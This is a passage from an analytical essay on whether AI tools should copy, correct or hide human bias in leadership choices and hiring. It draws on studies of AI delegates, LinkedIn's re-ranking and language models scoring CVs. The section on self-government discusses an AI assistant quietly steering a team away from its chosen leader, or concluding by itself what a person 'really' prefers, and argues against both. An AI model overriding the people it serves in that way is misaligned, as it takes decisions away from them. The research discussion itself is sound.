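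The final statements were worth about as much to participants with the trained delegates as with the real critiques, even when delegates replaced the whole group. Models without the extra training did clearly worse. However, these values are a separate model's estimates, and nobody asked the participants themselves.

Defining representation by outcomes also means that a delegate can do well partly because the process ignores the person it represents. The mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed sharply from the rest. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's critique with a delegate's, a model that compared the resulting statements rated good and poor delegates about equally. If Ruth's team usually overlooks her, her delegate could meet the standard by being overlooked just as often.

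Jarrett and colleagues intend their delegates for simulation and do not recommend letting them make real decisions, partly because the delegates carry over people's biases. But people may soon send agents to negotiate for them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide if they agreed on a price. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned more when their agents got better deals.

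The AI agents negotiating for people had no information about who had written their instructions, but the writers' individual characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation in results. The wording of the instructions explained 63 percent of it. Results varied at least as much as they did when people negotiated for themselves.

The agents' resemblance to their owners is less encouraging for representation than it first appears. Imas and colleagues had given everyone the same goal, so the differences between agents should not reflect what people wanted. Some people were better at instructing an agent, a skill the researchers call "machine fluency". Gender also predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. An agent that loses its owner $500 because of a badly worded prompt has carried over one of the owner's traits, but not one the owner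 wanted it to have.

A critic of faithful delegates can object that copying what people do may not serve what they want. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and Naushan, 2023) raises this objection to algorithms that learn preferences from behaviour, because psychological biases affect how people behave. *Automating Automaticity* applies it to prejudice, since people's snap decisions are usually more prejudiced than their deliberate ones and can conflict with what they consciously intend.

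*Automating Automaticity* reports an audit of Facebook in the US and India that fits this account. The News Feed, where people react to posts quickly, was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends and Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. The audit detected no such bias in People You May Know, where users choose more carefully. The two features differ in other ways, but a laboratory experiment also found that algorithms trained on more automatic behaviour were more biased.

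If Tom's vote for Martin was a snap judgment he would regret, a delegate that voted for Ruth might represent him better. Someone who favours mirroring can accept this as long as Tom is the one who decides. The delegate could learn from choices he made slowly, or ask him whether he really wants to back the most talkative candidate again. It should not conclude by itself that Tom really prefers Ruth, because a designer could justify overriding almost any choice that way.

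### Leaving a group's values alone

The argument from self-government is about who has the authority to change a decision. If a team may choose its own leader, it may also decide what it wants in a leader. An assistant that quietly steers the team towards someone else gives the vendor part of that choice. The team can argue with a biased manager, but it did not appoint the vendor and cannot vote it out. The vendor also sells the same assistant to thousands of teams, so one engineer's correction for bias applies to all of them.

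This argument holds even when a team chooses badly. If a club elects a mediocre chairman, it has made a mistake, but the choice belongs to the club, and the company that supplies its meeting software has no right to prevent it.

However, this argument supports mirroring less than it may seem to. An assistant that recommends Martin because the team would probably elect him also influences the team, since it gives his supporters another reason to back him, and the team did not authorize that influence either. If the worry is the vendor's influence, an assistant that recommends nobody avoids it better than one that agrees with the majority.

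It is also unclear whether a group's right to govern itself extends to biases it would reject. Some participants in the leadership experiment said they abandoned the candidate they thought best because they expected that person to lose. If team members do the same, the team could come to favour men even if no member believes that men lead better, and an assistant that reproduced this pattern would not reflect any member's values.

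Correcting biases like that seems compatible with self-government, provided that the group has agreed to it. Ruth's team might decide in advance that the assistant should speak up whenever the group is about to pass over a strong candidate who says little. The agreement matters because a vendor can only guess what the team would disown on reflection, and asking the team takes very little effort.

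Other groups would stand by their bias. Suppose most of Ruth's colleagues say openly that men make better leaders. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* draws on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that people who exercise power over others owe them a justification they could accept. Its example is landlords who refuse tenants because of their religion, and a rental agency whose scoring system learns to do the same from the landlords' records. Putting the bias into code does not excuse it, so if the landlords' decisions fail this standard, the scores probably do too.

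Like the tenants, job applicants do not belong to the group that makes the decision. A hiring panel's right to govern its own firm does not extend to them, so self-government gives very little support to a screening tool that copies the panel's bias. Ruth's case is harder because she belongs to the team and has a vote. Still, the majority's right to choose a leader does not obviously include a right to discount one member because of her sex. The argument from self-government is much stronger as an objection to hidden corrections than as a defence of every bias a group has.

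### Showing people a bias they had missed

A tool that faithfully copies people's decisions may also help them find and correct their own biases. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* gives the example of Amazon, which in 2015 tested a program for sorting job applicants and soon scrapped it because it favoured men's résumés. Carey Morewedge, a professor at the university, argues that the program had picked up the bias of Amazon's managers. Bias is hard to prove in a single hiring decision, but a model that combines many decisions can reveal it.

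*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested whether people recognize their own bias more readily when they see it in an algorithm. The nine experiments had more than 6,000 participants in total. In the first, people said how likely they were to rent fictional Airbnb listings. Each listing showed a star rating and a host's name that was either distinctively African American or distinctively white.

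The researchers then explained that a host's race can bias such ratings. They showed each participant a set of ratings and asked how likely it was that bias had influenced the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some participants saw their own ratings under their own name. Others saw their own ratings labeled as the work of an algorithm or another person, and others saw the output of a real algorithm trained on their ratings.

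People saw more bias when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, even if the ratings were their own. The researchers found the same effect for age, gender and attractiveness, using profiles of ride-hailing drivers. Morewedge writes in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the effect persisted when participants could earn a bonus for matching another participant's judgment of the same ratings. It also appeared among participants from the disadvantaged group. It did not appear when people were asked about a reasonable influence, such as a listing's star rating.

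Çeliktutan and colleagues attribute this partly to a "bias blind spot". People who check their own decisions for bias look for a biased thought and usually don't remember having one, but when they check someone else's decisions, they can only look at the results. In the final experiment, participants could revise the ratings. They made more corrections when they believed an algorithm had produced them, and the revised ratings were less biased.

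This is good evidence that people judge the same decisions more strictly when they don't think of them as their own. It is weaker evidence for mirroring tools, because the label alone produced the effect, without any algorithm. Attributing the ratings to another person worked about as well. Participants had also been asked to look for a specific bias.

In the hiring experiment in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants relied on a biased system much as they relied on one that made unsystematic errors. They edited some of the biased system's scores, but they could do this without explicitly noticing that its errors followed a pattern.

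A tool that reproduces bias may even strengthen it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that working with a biased algorithm made people more biased by about as much as working with an accurate one made them more accurate. Yet participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one. A team whose assistant names Martin every month may become more confident about Martin.

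The best reply is that a tool can expose a bias without giving advice. A company could train a mirroring model on its recruiters' past decisions, run it on pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name, and show the recruiters how the scores changed. The model would not affect any real applicant, and the company would be showing the recruiters where to look, as the experimenters did.

### Copies that fit some people better than others

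All four arguments depend on a tool copying different people about equally well, and there are signs that current models do not. In the leadership experiment, when group members used aliases, Gemini and GPT matched the human group's choice more often than chance only if the group had elected a man. Hu and colleagues found that asking a model to simulate a group defined by gender lowered its score by 1.2 points on average, compared with 9.9 points for a group defined by religious practice. They chose questions on which groups differed widely, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

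A model that copies some human choices more accurately than others can add bias as well as reproduce it. Suppose that 100 teams each choose between a man and a woman, and 55 elect the man. A model matches the team's choice 80 percent of the time when the team elected the man and 60 percent of the time when it elected the woman. The model elects 44 of the same 55 men, plus 18 men in teams that had chosen a woman. It agrees with the human teams 71 percent of the time, but it raises the share of men elected from 55 percent to 62 percent.

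A planner using this model would overestimate how often teams choose men. Voters who prefer women would get less reliable delegates than voters who prefer men, and a team that used the model to examine its own bias would partly be measuring the model's bias. A developer can check for the problem by reporting the match rate separately for teams that elected men and teams that elected women. This check works only for elections people have already held.

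## The case for tools that counteract bias

In the Lost at Sea elections, a group could lose money by choosing a less able man over its best member, so a tool that corrected the bias would have helped the group get what it wanted. Other reasons for correcting bias apply even when the group loses nothing. They concern what people owe to someone like Ruth, and what a designer is responsible for after finding a bias in a tool. None of these reasons determines how large a correction should be or how to make it.

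### What people choose and what they would endorse

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, and informed preference, which is what they would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. An assistant that recommends Martin follows the team's revealed preference. If the members would switch to Ruth after seeing everyone's record side by side, an assistant that recommends Ruth follows their informed preference.

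Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have the advantage of being based on behaviour a system can observe. But many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A team that elects Martin may want a confident speaker, or it may want the best scorer and misjudge who that is. Its members may also each vote for him because they expect the others to. The votes would look the same in all these cases, but good advice would differ.

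Gabriel also has moral objections. People sometimes choose what harms them, often out of ignorance, or want to restrict or hurt others. They also adapt their wishes to what they expect to get. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how people with few opportunities can become reconciled to going without. In the Zurich experiment, expected votes accounted for most of the gap between men's and women's willingness to lead. If Ruth expects to lose and therefore says she doesn't want to lead, a tool that leaves her off the ballot is acting on her low expectations rather than her wishes.

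According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), there is an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so an AI system should treat a preference as evidence of what someone values rather than as its goal. On this view, a vote for Martin is evidence about what the team wants in a leader, and the assistant can weigh it against other evidence, such as the members' statement that they want to win.

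Nobody can observe an informed preference, so, as Gabriel says, a designer has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences people show. In Lost at Sea, this correction is fairly trustworthy because the researchers can see who scored best. But in hiring, nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done, so the designer's guess about what a recruiter missed may be no better than the recruiter's judgment.

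Some team decisions have no independent right answer. Suppose Ruth's team is choosing someone to represent it to senior management. Being trusted by colleagues is part of the job, so candidates can't be scored apart from what the members think of them. If the team still prefers Martin after hearing from everyone, an assistant that insists on Ruth is only adding another opinion.

The argument also fails against people who understand their bias and stand by it. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a fully informed and rational person can have any aim, including harming others. Sangiuliano's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Discrimination*, describes a restaurateur who would lose racist customers if he hired staff of a certain race. Race is then relevant to his profits, but refusing to hire those people still seems discriminatory. A tool that served only his informed aims would help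 him turn them away. The argument from a group's own aims therefore gives people who sincerely want the best person a good reason to accept correction, provided that someone can tell who the best person is, but it does not help the applicants the restaurateur rejects.

### The wrong to the person passed over

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing between people on the basis of a trait is wrong when it demeans any of them. Employers constantly distinguish between people, and most of these distinctions demean nobody. Sangiuliano illustrates the difference with a man who fires a woman because of her sex. Given the history of women's treatment at work, the firing conveys that women matter less. Firing her because of the number of syllables in her surname would be unreasonable but would not convey that message.

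On rival accounts, discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's attitudes, such as giving a woman's interests less weight than a man's. These accounts are hard to apply to software, which may have no attitude towards anyone. On Hellman's account, a decision can demean someone even if nobody intends it to. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies this account to algorithms and adds that a decision can demean people whether or not they see it that way. An assistant that recommends Martin because he is a man can therefore demean Ruth, and repeating what her colleagues would have done is no more of an excuse than a restaurateur's deference to his customers.

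This account has gaps. Hellman holds that only someone with power over a person can demean them, and Ruth's colleagues are her peers. Sangiuliano relays a counterexample from the philosopher Sophia Moreau, in which a male student keeps a female classmate out of a study group because of her sex. He seems to demean her without having more power than she does. Critics also doubt that a demeaning message matters by itself. If a tourist unknowingly uses a local slur and hurts nobody, it is hard to say what is wrong with using it.

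The most important gap for AI tools is hidden bias. If women hedge more than men in their CVs, a ranking model that lowers the scores of people who hedge might rank women lower without using their sex. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) considers an explicit classification by race or sex more likely to demean people than a neutral-looking rule that happens to affect one group more. If so, a tool that passes on bias through indirect cues may often not count as demeaning anyone.

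In the same work, Hellman develops a principle that covers such tools better. Someone compounds an injustice when they base a decision on it, or on its direct effects, and so make the harm worse. Her main example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner's abuse makes her more likely to die. The insurer did not abuse her, and the higher price may accurately reflect her risk, but the abuse now costs her money as well. Hellman argues that this is a moral reason against charging it.

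This principle applies to tools that pass on other people's bias. If sexist managers underrate women in performance reviews and an employer trains a screening tool on those reviews, the bias will harm women the managers never met. The employer has little defence, because the reviews are inaccurate measures of who works well and the tool will lead to worse hires.

In another of Hellman's examples, the employer has a better defence. Aliyah went to an unjustly underfunded school and lacks the skills an employer needs. Rejecting her compounds the injustice, but the employer's need is real. Hellman accepts that such needs can outweigh the principle against compounding injustice, which may then make a difference only for candidates who fall slightly short. The designer also rarely knows for certain that an injustice caused the pattern. Hellman thinks it is enough to act on the best evidence, and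 that the reason to avoid compounding an injustice grows stronger as an unjust cause becomes more likely.

So a tool can wrong people by passing on a bias it did not create, and the case against it is strongest when the data describe them inaccurately. But this does not mean the employer should raise women's scores, since it could instead replace the reviews with something better or stop using the tool.

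### Responsibility for a copied bias

Designers are also responsible for the bias a tool learns from managers' reviews, because they chose the reviews as training data and decided what the tool should predict. As Gabriel points out, learning from data does not avoid the moral question, since somebody has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from. If tests show that the tool underrates women, releasing it unchanged is a decision to keep the bias. Failing to test is a poor excuse, because it is easy to run the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name.

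A designer whose tool reproduces bias is harder to excuse when many people use it. One objection to blaming individuals for a group's disadvantage, as Sangiuliano explains, is that each person contributes almost nothing to it. That may be true of a single recruiter who prefers men, but it is much less plausible for the maker of a tool that many recruiters use. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic et al., 2025) cites LinkedIn's figure of 5.7 million recruiting professionals at 1.1 million companies on its Recruiter product.

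Critics can reply that correcting bias is also a choice, and one made by fewer people. Thousands of managers produced the pattern in the reviews, but a handful of employees at one company would decide how far to shift it. Gabriel warns that even a designer who had found the true moral theory would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagree, and that doing so with a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

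Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose the principles. Designers might start from principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights, or let people decide through votes and public discussion. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they might also ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would be Ruth or Martin would probably want the assistant to judge each member by their record. She would have less reason to accept a fixed bonus for women, unless she knew how much the team underrated them.

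The same few employees who would correct a known bias also decide whether to leave it in place, so the worry about a few people imposing their values applies to both choices. The designer has to justify either one, and can make a correction more legitimate by publishing its size and letting the people it affects contest it.

### Changing the data, the training or the instructions

A developer can correct a tool before, during or after the model's training. The simplest step before training is to remove an input that reflects discrimination, but this often fails because other inputs carry the same information. In an example from Hellman, a lender stops using income because discrimination has lowered Black applicants' pay. It uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination may have affected all of these too.

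Reweighting keeps the records but changes how much each one counts in training. Suppose an employer's past applicants were 60 men, of whom it hired 30, and 40 women, of whom it hired 10. A common formula gives each record the weight

weight = (group's share of applicants × outcome's share of applicants) / share of applicants with both

Women made up 40 percent of the applicants. The employer hired 40 percent of all applicants, and the women it hired made up 10 percent of all applicants. Each of those women gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1, or 1.6. By the same formula, the men it hired and the women it rejected get 0.8, and the men it rejected get 1.2. In the weighted records, for every 100 applicants, the employer hired 16 of 40 women and 24 of 60 men, or 40 percent of each group.

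The developer needs to know the sex of the people in the old records, but the finished tool does not need this information about new applicants. The new weights can make the tool better at finding good workers if the recruiters wrongly rejected women, but they can make it overrate women if the men were better qualified on average. The hiring records do not show which is true.

A developer can also add a fairness constraint to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. One version adds a penalty for unequal selection rates:

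objective = error rate + λ × gap between the groups' selection rates

The developer sets λ (lambda) to choose how much accuracy to give up for a narrower gap. Suppose one model gets 20 percent of past cases wrong and has a gap of 0.20, while another gets 22 percent wrong and has a gap of 0.05. The first model has the lower total when λ is 0.1 (0.220 versus 0.225), but the second has the lower total when λ is 0.2 (0.230 versus 0.240). A stricter version rejects any model whose gap exceeds a fixed limit.

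This method also needs group labels during training but not necessarily afterwards. It makes two extra errors per hundred cases, but an "error" here only means disagreeing with past recruiters, who may have been wrong.

Developers who use another company's language model often cannot retrain it, but they can give it instructions. They might tell it to judge applicants only by evidence of skill and to ignore names, pronouns and tone. Unlike an instruction to make an allowance for women, this does not require knowing which group an applicant belongs to.

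An instruction is easy to write but has no equivalent of λ. "Make some allowance" could mean two points or twenty, and the model might ignore it altogether. In the leadership experiment, models given the same voting instructions elected quite different shares of men. Instructions can also lead a model to discard useful evidence. For example, a confident tone may help predict whether someone can sell, even if it is little help in predicting whether they can audit accounts. A developer with access to the model's internals could instead edit how it represents gender, which raises similar questions about how far the edit's effects extend.

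### Re-ranking a shortlist

Re-ranking changes the order of the results without changing the model or its scores. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the best-documented example in hiring, a system that LinkedIn built for recruiters searching for candidates.

The system sets a target share for each group and applies it at every rank, since recruiters pay most attention to the top of a list. For a group with target share p, the minimum number of places among the first k is p × k rounded down, and the maximum is p × k rounded up. The algorithm fills one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its best remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose group has not reached its maximum.

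Suppose women are 40 percent of the qualified candidates for a job, and the recruiter will see ten names. The best men score 95, 93, 91, 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82. The best women score 89, 85, 81 and 78.

| Place | Minimum women so far | By score alone | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 93 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 91 | Woman, 89 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 90 | Man, 91 |
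| 5 | 2 | Woman, 89 | Woman, 85 |
| 6 | 2 | Man, 88 | Man, 90 |
| 7 | 2 | Man, 86 | Man, 88 |
| 8 | 3 | Woman, 85 | Woman, 81 |
| 9 | 3 | Man, 84 | Man, 86 |
| 10 | 4 | Man, 82 | Woman, 78 |

The first two places go to the highest scores because the minimum for women is still zero. At the third place the minimum rises to one, so the woman with 89 moves ahead of the men with 91 and 90. At the sixth, women already have their two places, and the man with 90 takes the place on his score. The final list has four women instead of two, and the men with 84 and 82 have dropped off it.

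If the scores are fair, re-ranking lowers the average quality of the list from 88.3 to 87.6. But if the model underrates every woman by 5 points, re-ranking raises the true average from 89.3 to 89.6. Whether re-ranking improves the list therefore depends on why the women scored lower.

The choice of target matters just as much. LinkedIn's target was each gender's share of the candidates who met the recruiter's search criteria, so the algorithm did not correct bias in the criteria themselves. If the recruiter in the example also asked for ten years of unbroken experience, women might fall from 40 percent of the qualified candidates to 20 percent. Their minimum would then be two places in ten. If the same twelve people still ranked highest, the list by score alone would already meet that minimum, and the algorithm would change nothing.

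Re-ranking also needs more information than the other methods because it uses every candidate's group at the moment of decision. That brings it close to adjusting test scores by group, which US law bans. The algorithm LinkedIn chose is certain to meet every group's minimum only when there are three groups or fewer, so it could fail when sex is combined with several age bands. Geyik and colleagues offer another algorithm that works for any number of groups, but in their simulations it kept somewhat less of the original score order.

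LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The proportion of searches that met the minimums at every rank rose from 33 to 95 percent. In the top 100 results, the less well represented gender rose from an average of about 77 percent of its target share to about 99 percent. Geyik and colleagues found no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates replied positively, and LinkedIn extended the system to all its recruiters. This is good evidence that re-ranking did not put recruiters off, but message counts don't measure the quality of their hires.

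### What LinkedIn does now

LinkedIn has since changed its methods, or at least how it describes them. Behzad and colleagues summarize a 2023 account in which the company says it looks for the root cause of a disparity, explores remedies that do not use group information, and uses such information cautiously where it finds a justification. The company also described a notice shown to recruiters when a group is underrepresented in their results, with suggested changes to the search, but the researchers never saw one. They infer from searches they ran between December 2024 and May 2025 that LinkedIn probably still makes some group-aware adjustment, because women were underrepresented near the top of the results but close to their overall share by about the 75th place.

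Doing the same for race would be much harder. Only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates probabilities from names and locations, combines them in encrypted form to measure disparities, and then discards them. This protects members' privacy, but a re-ranking algorithm can't use the estimates because it needs a label for each person.

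Guessing the labels would introduce errors. Behzad and colleagues inferred gender from first names and agreed with human annotators 95 percent of the time, but agreement fell to 65.5 percent when they inferred race from full names using four categories. A re-ranker that relied on such guesses would often move the wrong people up the ranking.

LinkedIn now also sells an AI agent called Hiring Assistant. HR Brew (2025) reported that it finds candidates and shows recruiters the skills behind each recommendation. If a system like this moved a woman from eleventh place to eighth to meet a minimum share of women, a list of her skills would only partly explain her rank. A company that wants recruiters to be able to question its corrections would also have to tell them about the minimum.

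## The case for hiding who people are

People who favor hiding identity think a tool should remove the cues that trigger bias, rather than copy the bias or offset it. The tool takes out a person's name, picture and pronouns before anyone judges them, so the judges have to rely on what remains. Unlike re-ranking a shortlist, this doesn't require a group label for every applicant or a decision about how many places each group should get.

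### A correction that sets its own size

The main appeal of hiding who applicants are is that nobody has to set a target for any group or know how biased the recruiters are. Suppose one recruiter marks every woman down by 5 points and a colleague treats men and women alike. Adding 3 points to every woman's score would leave the first recruiter's scores for women 2 points too low and make the second's 3 points too high. Hiding applicants' sex corrects the first recruiter's scores and leaves the second's unchanged, provided nothing else in the application reveals it.

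Hiding who people are also avoids the problem LinkedIn would face with race, since a tool can delete a name without knowing the person's race. And a man who misses the shortlist can't complain that the tool gave his place to a woman to meet a minimum.

Hiding applicants' group membership counters discrimination based on accurate group averages as well as discrimination based on dislike. In the earlier example, the employer hired an applicant from group A and rejected one from group B with the same test result, because 50 percent of A but only 30 percent of B were qualified. If the groups apply in equal numbers and the employer can't tell them apart, it must start from the overall rate of 40 percent. Each applicant then has a 73 percent chance of being qualified, so the employer hires both because this is above the two-thirds it requires. However, it expects to lose about 0.1 on each group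 B applicant it hires with this result, where a qualified worker is worth 1.

A name can change how people judge a résumé. Fortune (2026) described a test in which two groups of reviewers judged the same AI-assisted résumé, one under the name Emily and the other under the name James. Emily's reviewers were 22 percent more likely to question whether she could be trusted and twice as likely to doubt that she could do the job. One reviewer took her use of AI as a sign that she lacked the skills, while another thought James "just needed a bit of help".

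### Trials of anonymous job applications

Parts of the city administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, tried removing names and other identifying details from job applications. *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2012) compared this with the city's ordinary hiring. Anonymity raised the chance of an interview for women and for applicants of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but the study found no such gain for applicants of non-Western origin. The city did not choose the workplaces at random, so other differences between them may have contributed to these results.

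*Anonymous Job Applications of Fresh Ph.D. Economists* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) describes a randomized trial at a European research institute. Anonymity did not, in general, affect the chance of an interview. But women were more likely than men to get an interview with ordinary applications, and this advantage disappeared when applications were anonymous.

The best-known trial had a worse result. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme run by the French public employment service. The service randomly assigned firms that agreed to take part to receive either ordinary CVs or CVs without the name, address, age and similar details. The study focused on immigrants, children of immigrants and people from deprived neighbourhoods. About one in ten of these candidates got an interview with ordinary CVs, but only about one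 in 22 with anonymous ones. Other candidates did somewhat better with anonymous CVs.

Behaghel and colleagues' explanation is that recruiters who could see a candidate's background had been making allowances for it. Take a long gap in employment. Suppose that half the applicants in each group are good workers. In the majority, 10 percent of good workers and 40 percent of weak ones have such a gap. In the minority, the figures are 30 and 45 percent, because employers have turned away more of its good workers. A gap is then weaker evidence against a minority applicant:

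- A majority applicant with a gap has a 20 percent chance of being a good worker.
- A minority applicant with a gap has a 40 percent chance.
- An anonymous applicant with a gap has a 32 percent chance, if the groups are equally large.

A recruiter who interviews anyone with at least a 35 percent chance would interview the minority applicant when the CV carries a name and reject the same person when it doesn't. The recruiter rejects the nameless CV because it lacks the information needed to interpret the gap, not out of prejudice.

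The choice of firms matters just as much. Firms could refuse to take part, and those that refused tended to interview minority candidates less often than the volunteers did. So the service mostly hid names from recruiters who were already well disposed towards these candidates. The trial's result is a good reason not to expect much from voluntary anonymity, but it doesn't show what would happen if a government made every firm adopt it.

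An Australian exercise supports the same conclusion as the French one. *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017) reports that the government's Behavioural Economics Team asked more than 2,000 public servants to shortlist candidates for a hypothetical senior job. They were about 3 percent more likely to pick a woman, and about 3 percent less likely to pick a man, when they could see candidates' identities than when these were hidden.

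These results are less contradictory than they look. Removing names removes their effect on recruiters, so anonymity helps groups that recruiters were marking down and hurts groups they were favouring. An employer that doesn't know which way its recruiters are biased can't know whether anonymity will help. This weakens the claim that hiding who people are removes the need to measure bias.

### What the remaining text gives away

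Leakage occurs when an application still carries information about a person's group after someone has removed the obvious identity cues. Some of the remaining clues are easy to find, such as the name of a women's college, a period of maternity leave or a mention of a husband. An editor can delete these, though removing the maternity leave creates an unexplained gap in the work history. Differences in wording are harder to remove, because no single word reveals the person's group.

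Leakage can do harm in two ways. A reader may work out that the applicant is probably a woman and judge her differently because of it. The wording may also lower her score even if the reader never guesses her sex. If a screening tool scores "led" higher than "supported", and people who write about women use "supported" more often, women will score lower even when the employer hides their names.

People write this way without any help from AI. Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* describes research on academics' reference letters, which found that senior men tended to use more stereotyped language than their female colleagues. People described as standouts were more likely to get a place at a top university, while those praised mainly for hard work were less likely to. Blacking out the name at the top of each letter would not remove this language.

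### The 2026 study of CVs written by language models

*Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026, examined leakage when AI both writes and judges job applications. Antipov (2026) described the study in detail for a Russian technology news site in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. The researchers used six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. They generated 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, varying only the applicant's sex, then had models score the candidates and suggest a salary.

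The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, then trained a separate program to tell from the remaining text whether the CV was meant for a man or a woman. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

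Suppose a tool hides names, but its screening model guesses sex as accurately as that program and takes points off everyone it classes as a woman. By a rough calculation, it would penalize 81 of every 100 women and 19 of every 100 men, so 62 percent of the original gap would remain. This assumption is pessimistic, because the researchers trained their program only to guess sex, and a screening model may never do so. The 81 percent also comes from CVs written by models that had been told the applicant's sex. A CV that Ruth wrote herself might make her sex easier or harder to guess.

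According to Antipov, models sometimes scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated sex. Hiding that information can remove this effect, so it can still help. However, the wording of the CVs also affected the scores, and hiding the stated sex leaves that effect in place.

Which sex benefited depended on the job. In occupations less than 10 percent female, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men and were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening. In occupations more than 80 percent female, they scored higher than men by about the same percentage. Across all 98 occupations, the gap nearly vanished. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, observes that a model can look fair on average without being fair in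 any particular occupation. He thinks this explains why earlier studies disagreed.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found further evidence of this pattern. They built more than 14,000 artificial CVs modelled on the Mexican labour market and changed only the name and reported gender. Female candidates for jobs such as truck driver scored higher when presented as men, and male candidates for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when presented as women. Hiding names should reduce this kind of bias, since nothing else in the CVs changed. That would help women who want to drive trucks and men who want to be nurses, without anyone having to decide how many of each there should be.

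The pay advice was less balanced. When the researchers stated the applicant's sex, the models suggested on average 1.6 percent less for women than for comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where men's and women's actual pay differs most, the gap was about $186. When a name was the only sign of sex, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest more.

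Instructions were a poor substitute for hiding an applicant's gender. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent. Giving the writing model detailed facts about the applicant's education and experience reduced the differences in wording, but the bias in scoring remained. So it may be easier to keep gender from leaking into a CV than to correct for it afterwards. A writing tool given Ruth's education and experience but not her gender should be less likely to fill her CV with stereotypes.

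Removing the name from a résumé won't undo bias if a model has already invented weaker facts about the person. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for women and as many for men, covering 54 occupations. ChatGPT consistently made the women younger and less experienced, then gave their résumés lower scores. Employers have good reason to prefer experience, so a screening tool that never saw the names could also score the women lower and appear to be judging on merit.

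Bias in writing applications and bias in screening them can also reinforce each other. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier stage of the Bocconi research, reported that bias against women increased when models did both tasks. Unlike the 2026 study, it found that the models discriminated against women overall. The newer models may differ, but in both versions women's disadvantage was clearest in male-dominated work.

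### Why hiding can fail differently for models

It helps to divide the gap in scores into two parts:

gap with names visible = gap from the text + gap from the name

Hiding an applicant's identity sets the second part to zero if the reader can't guess it. Whether this narrows the total gap depends on whether both parts favour the same group. Suppose the wording of women's CVs lowers their scores by 2 points on average. If their names lower the scores by another point, hiding the names cuts the gap from 3 points to 2. But if the reader instead adds 2 points on seeing a woman's name, hiding the names widens the gap from zero to 2 points.

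The French recruiters seem to have been in the second situation, and some language models may be too. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered application materials to imply a candidate's race and gender and found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that this comes from the further training developers use to reduce bias, though they could not confirm it. Such training may miss subtler cues, so a model could learn to favour candidates whose names identify them as women while still associating confident prose with competence. Hiding names would then remove the preference for women without changing how the model judges their prose.

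Qian and colleagues proposed the same explanation for Claude's shift towards men under aliases, though their evidence for it is suggestive. The CV study is another reason to be cautious about any general rule. In the occupations with the widest pay gaps, hiding women's names would remove a disadvantage to women in the pay advice from five of the models, but an advantage to them in the advice from GPT 5.4.

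People and models probably also differ in how much they pick up from the remaining text. A recruiter who skims a CV may not notice that it has slightly more words about helpfulness than usual. A model processes every word, and its training rewarded it for detecting faint patterns in how people write. So even where a name harms women with both recruiters and models, deleting it may protect them better from the recruiter's bias than from the model's.

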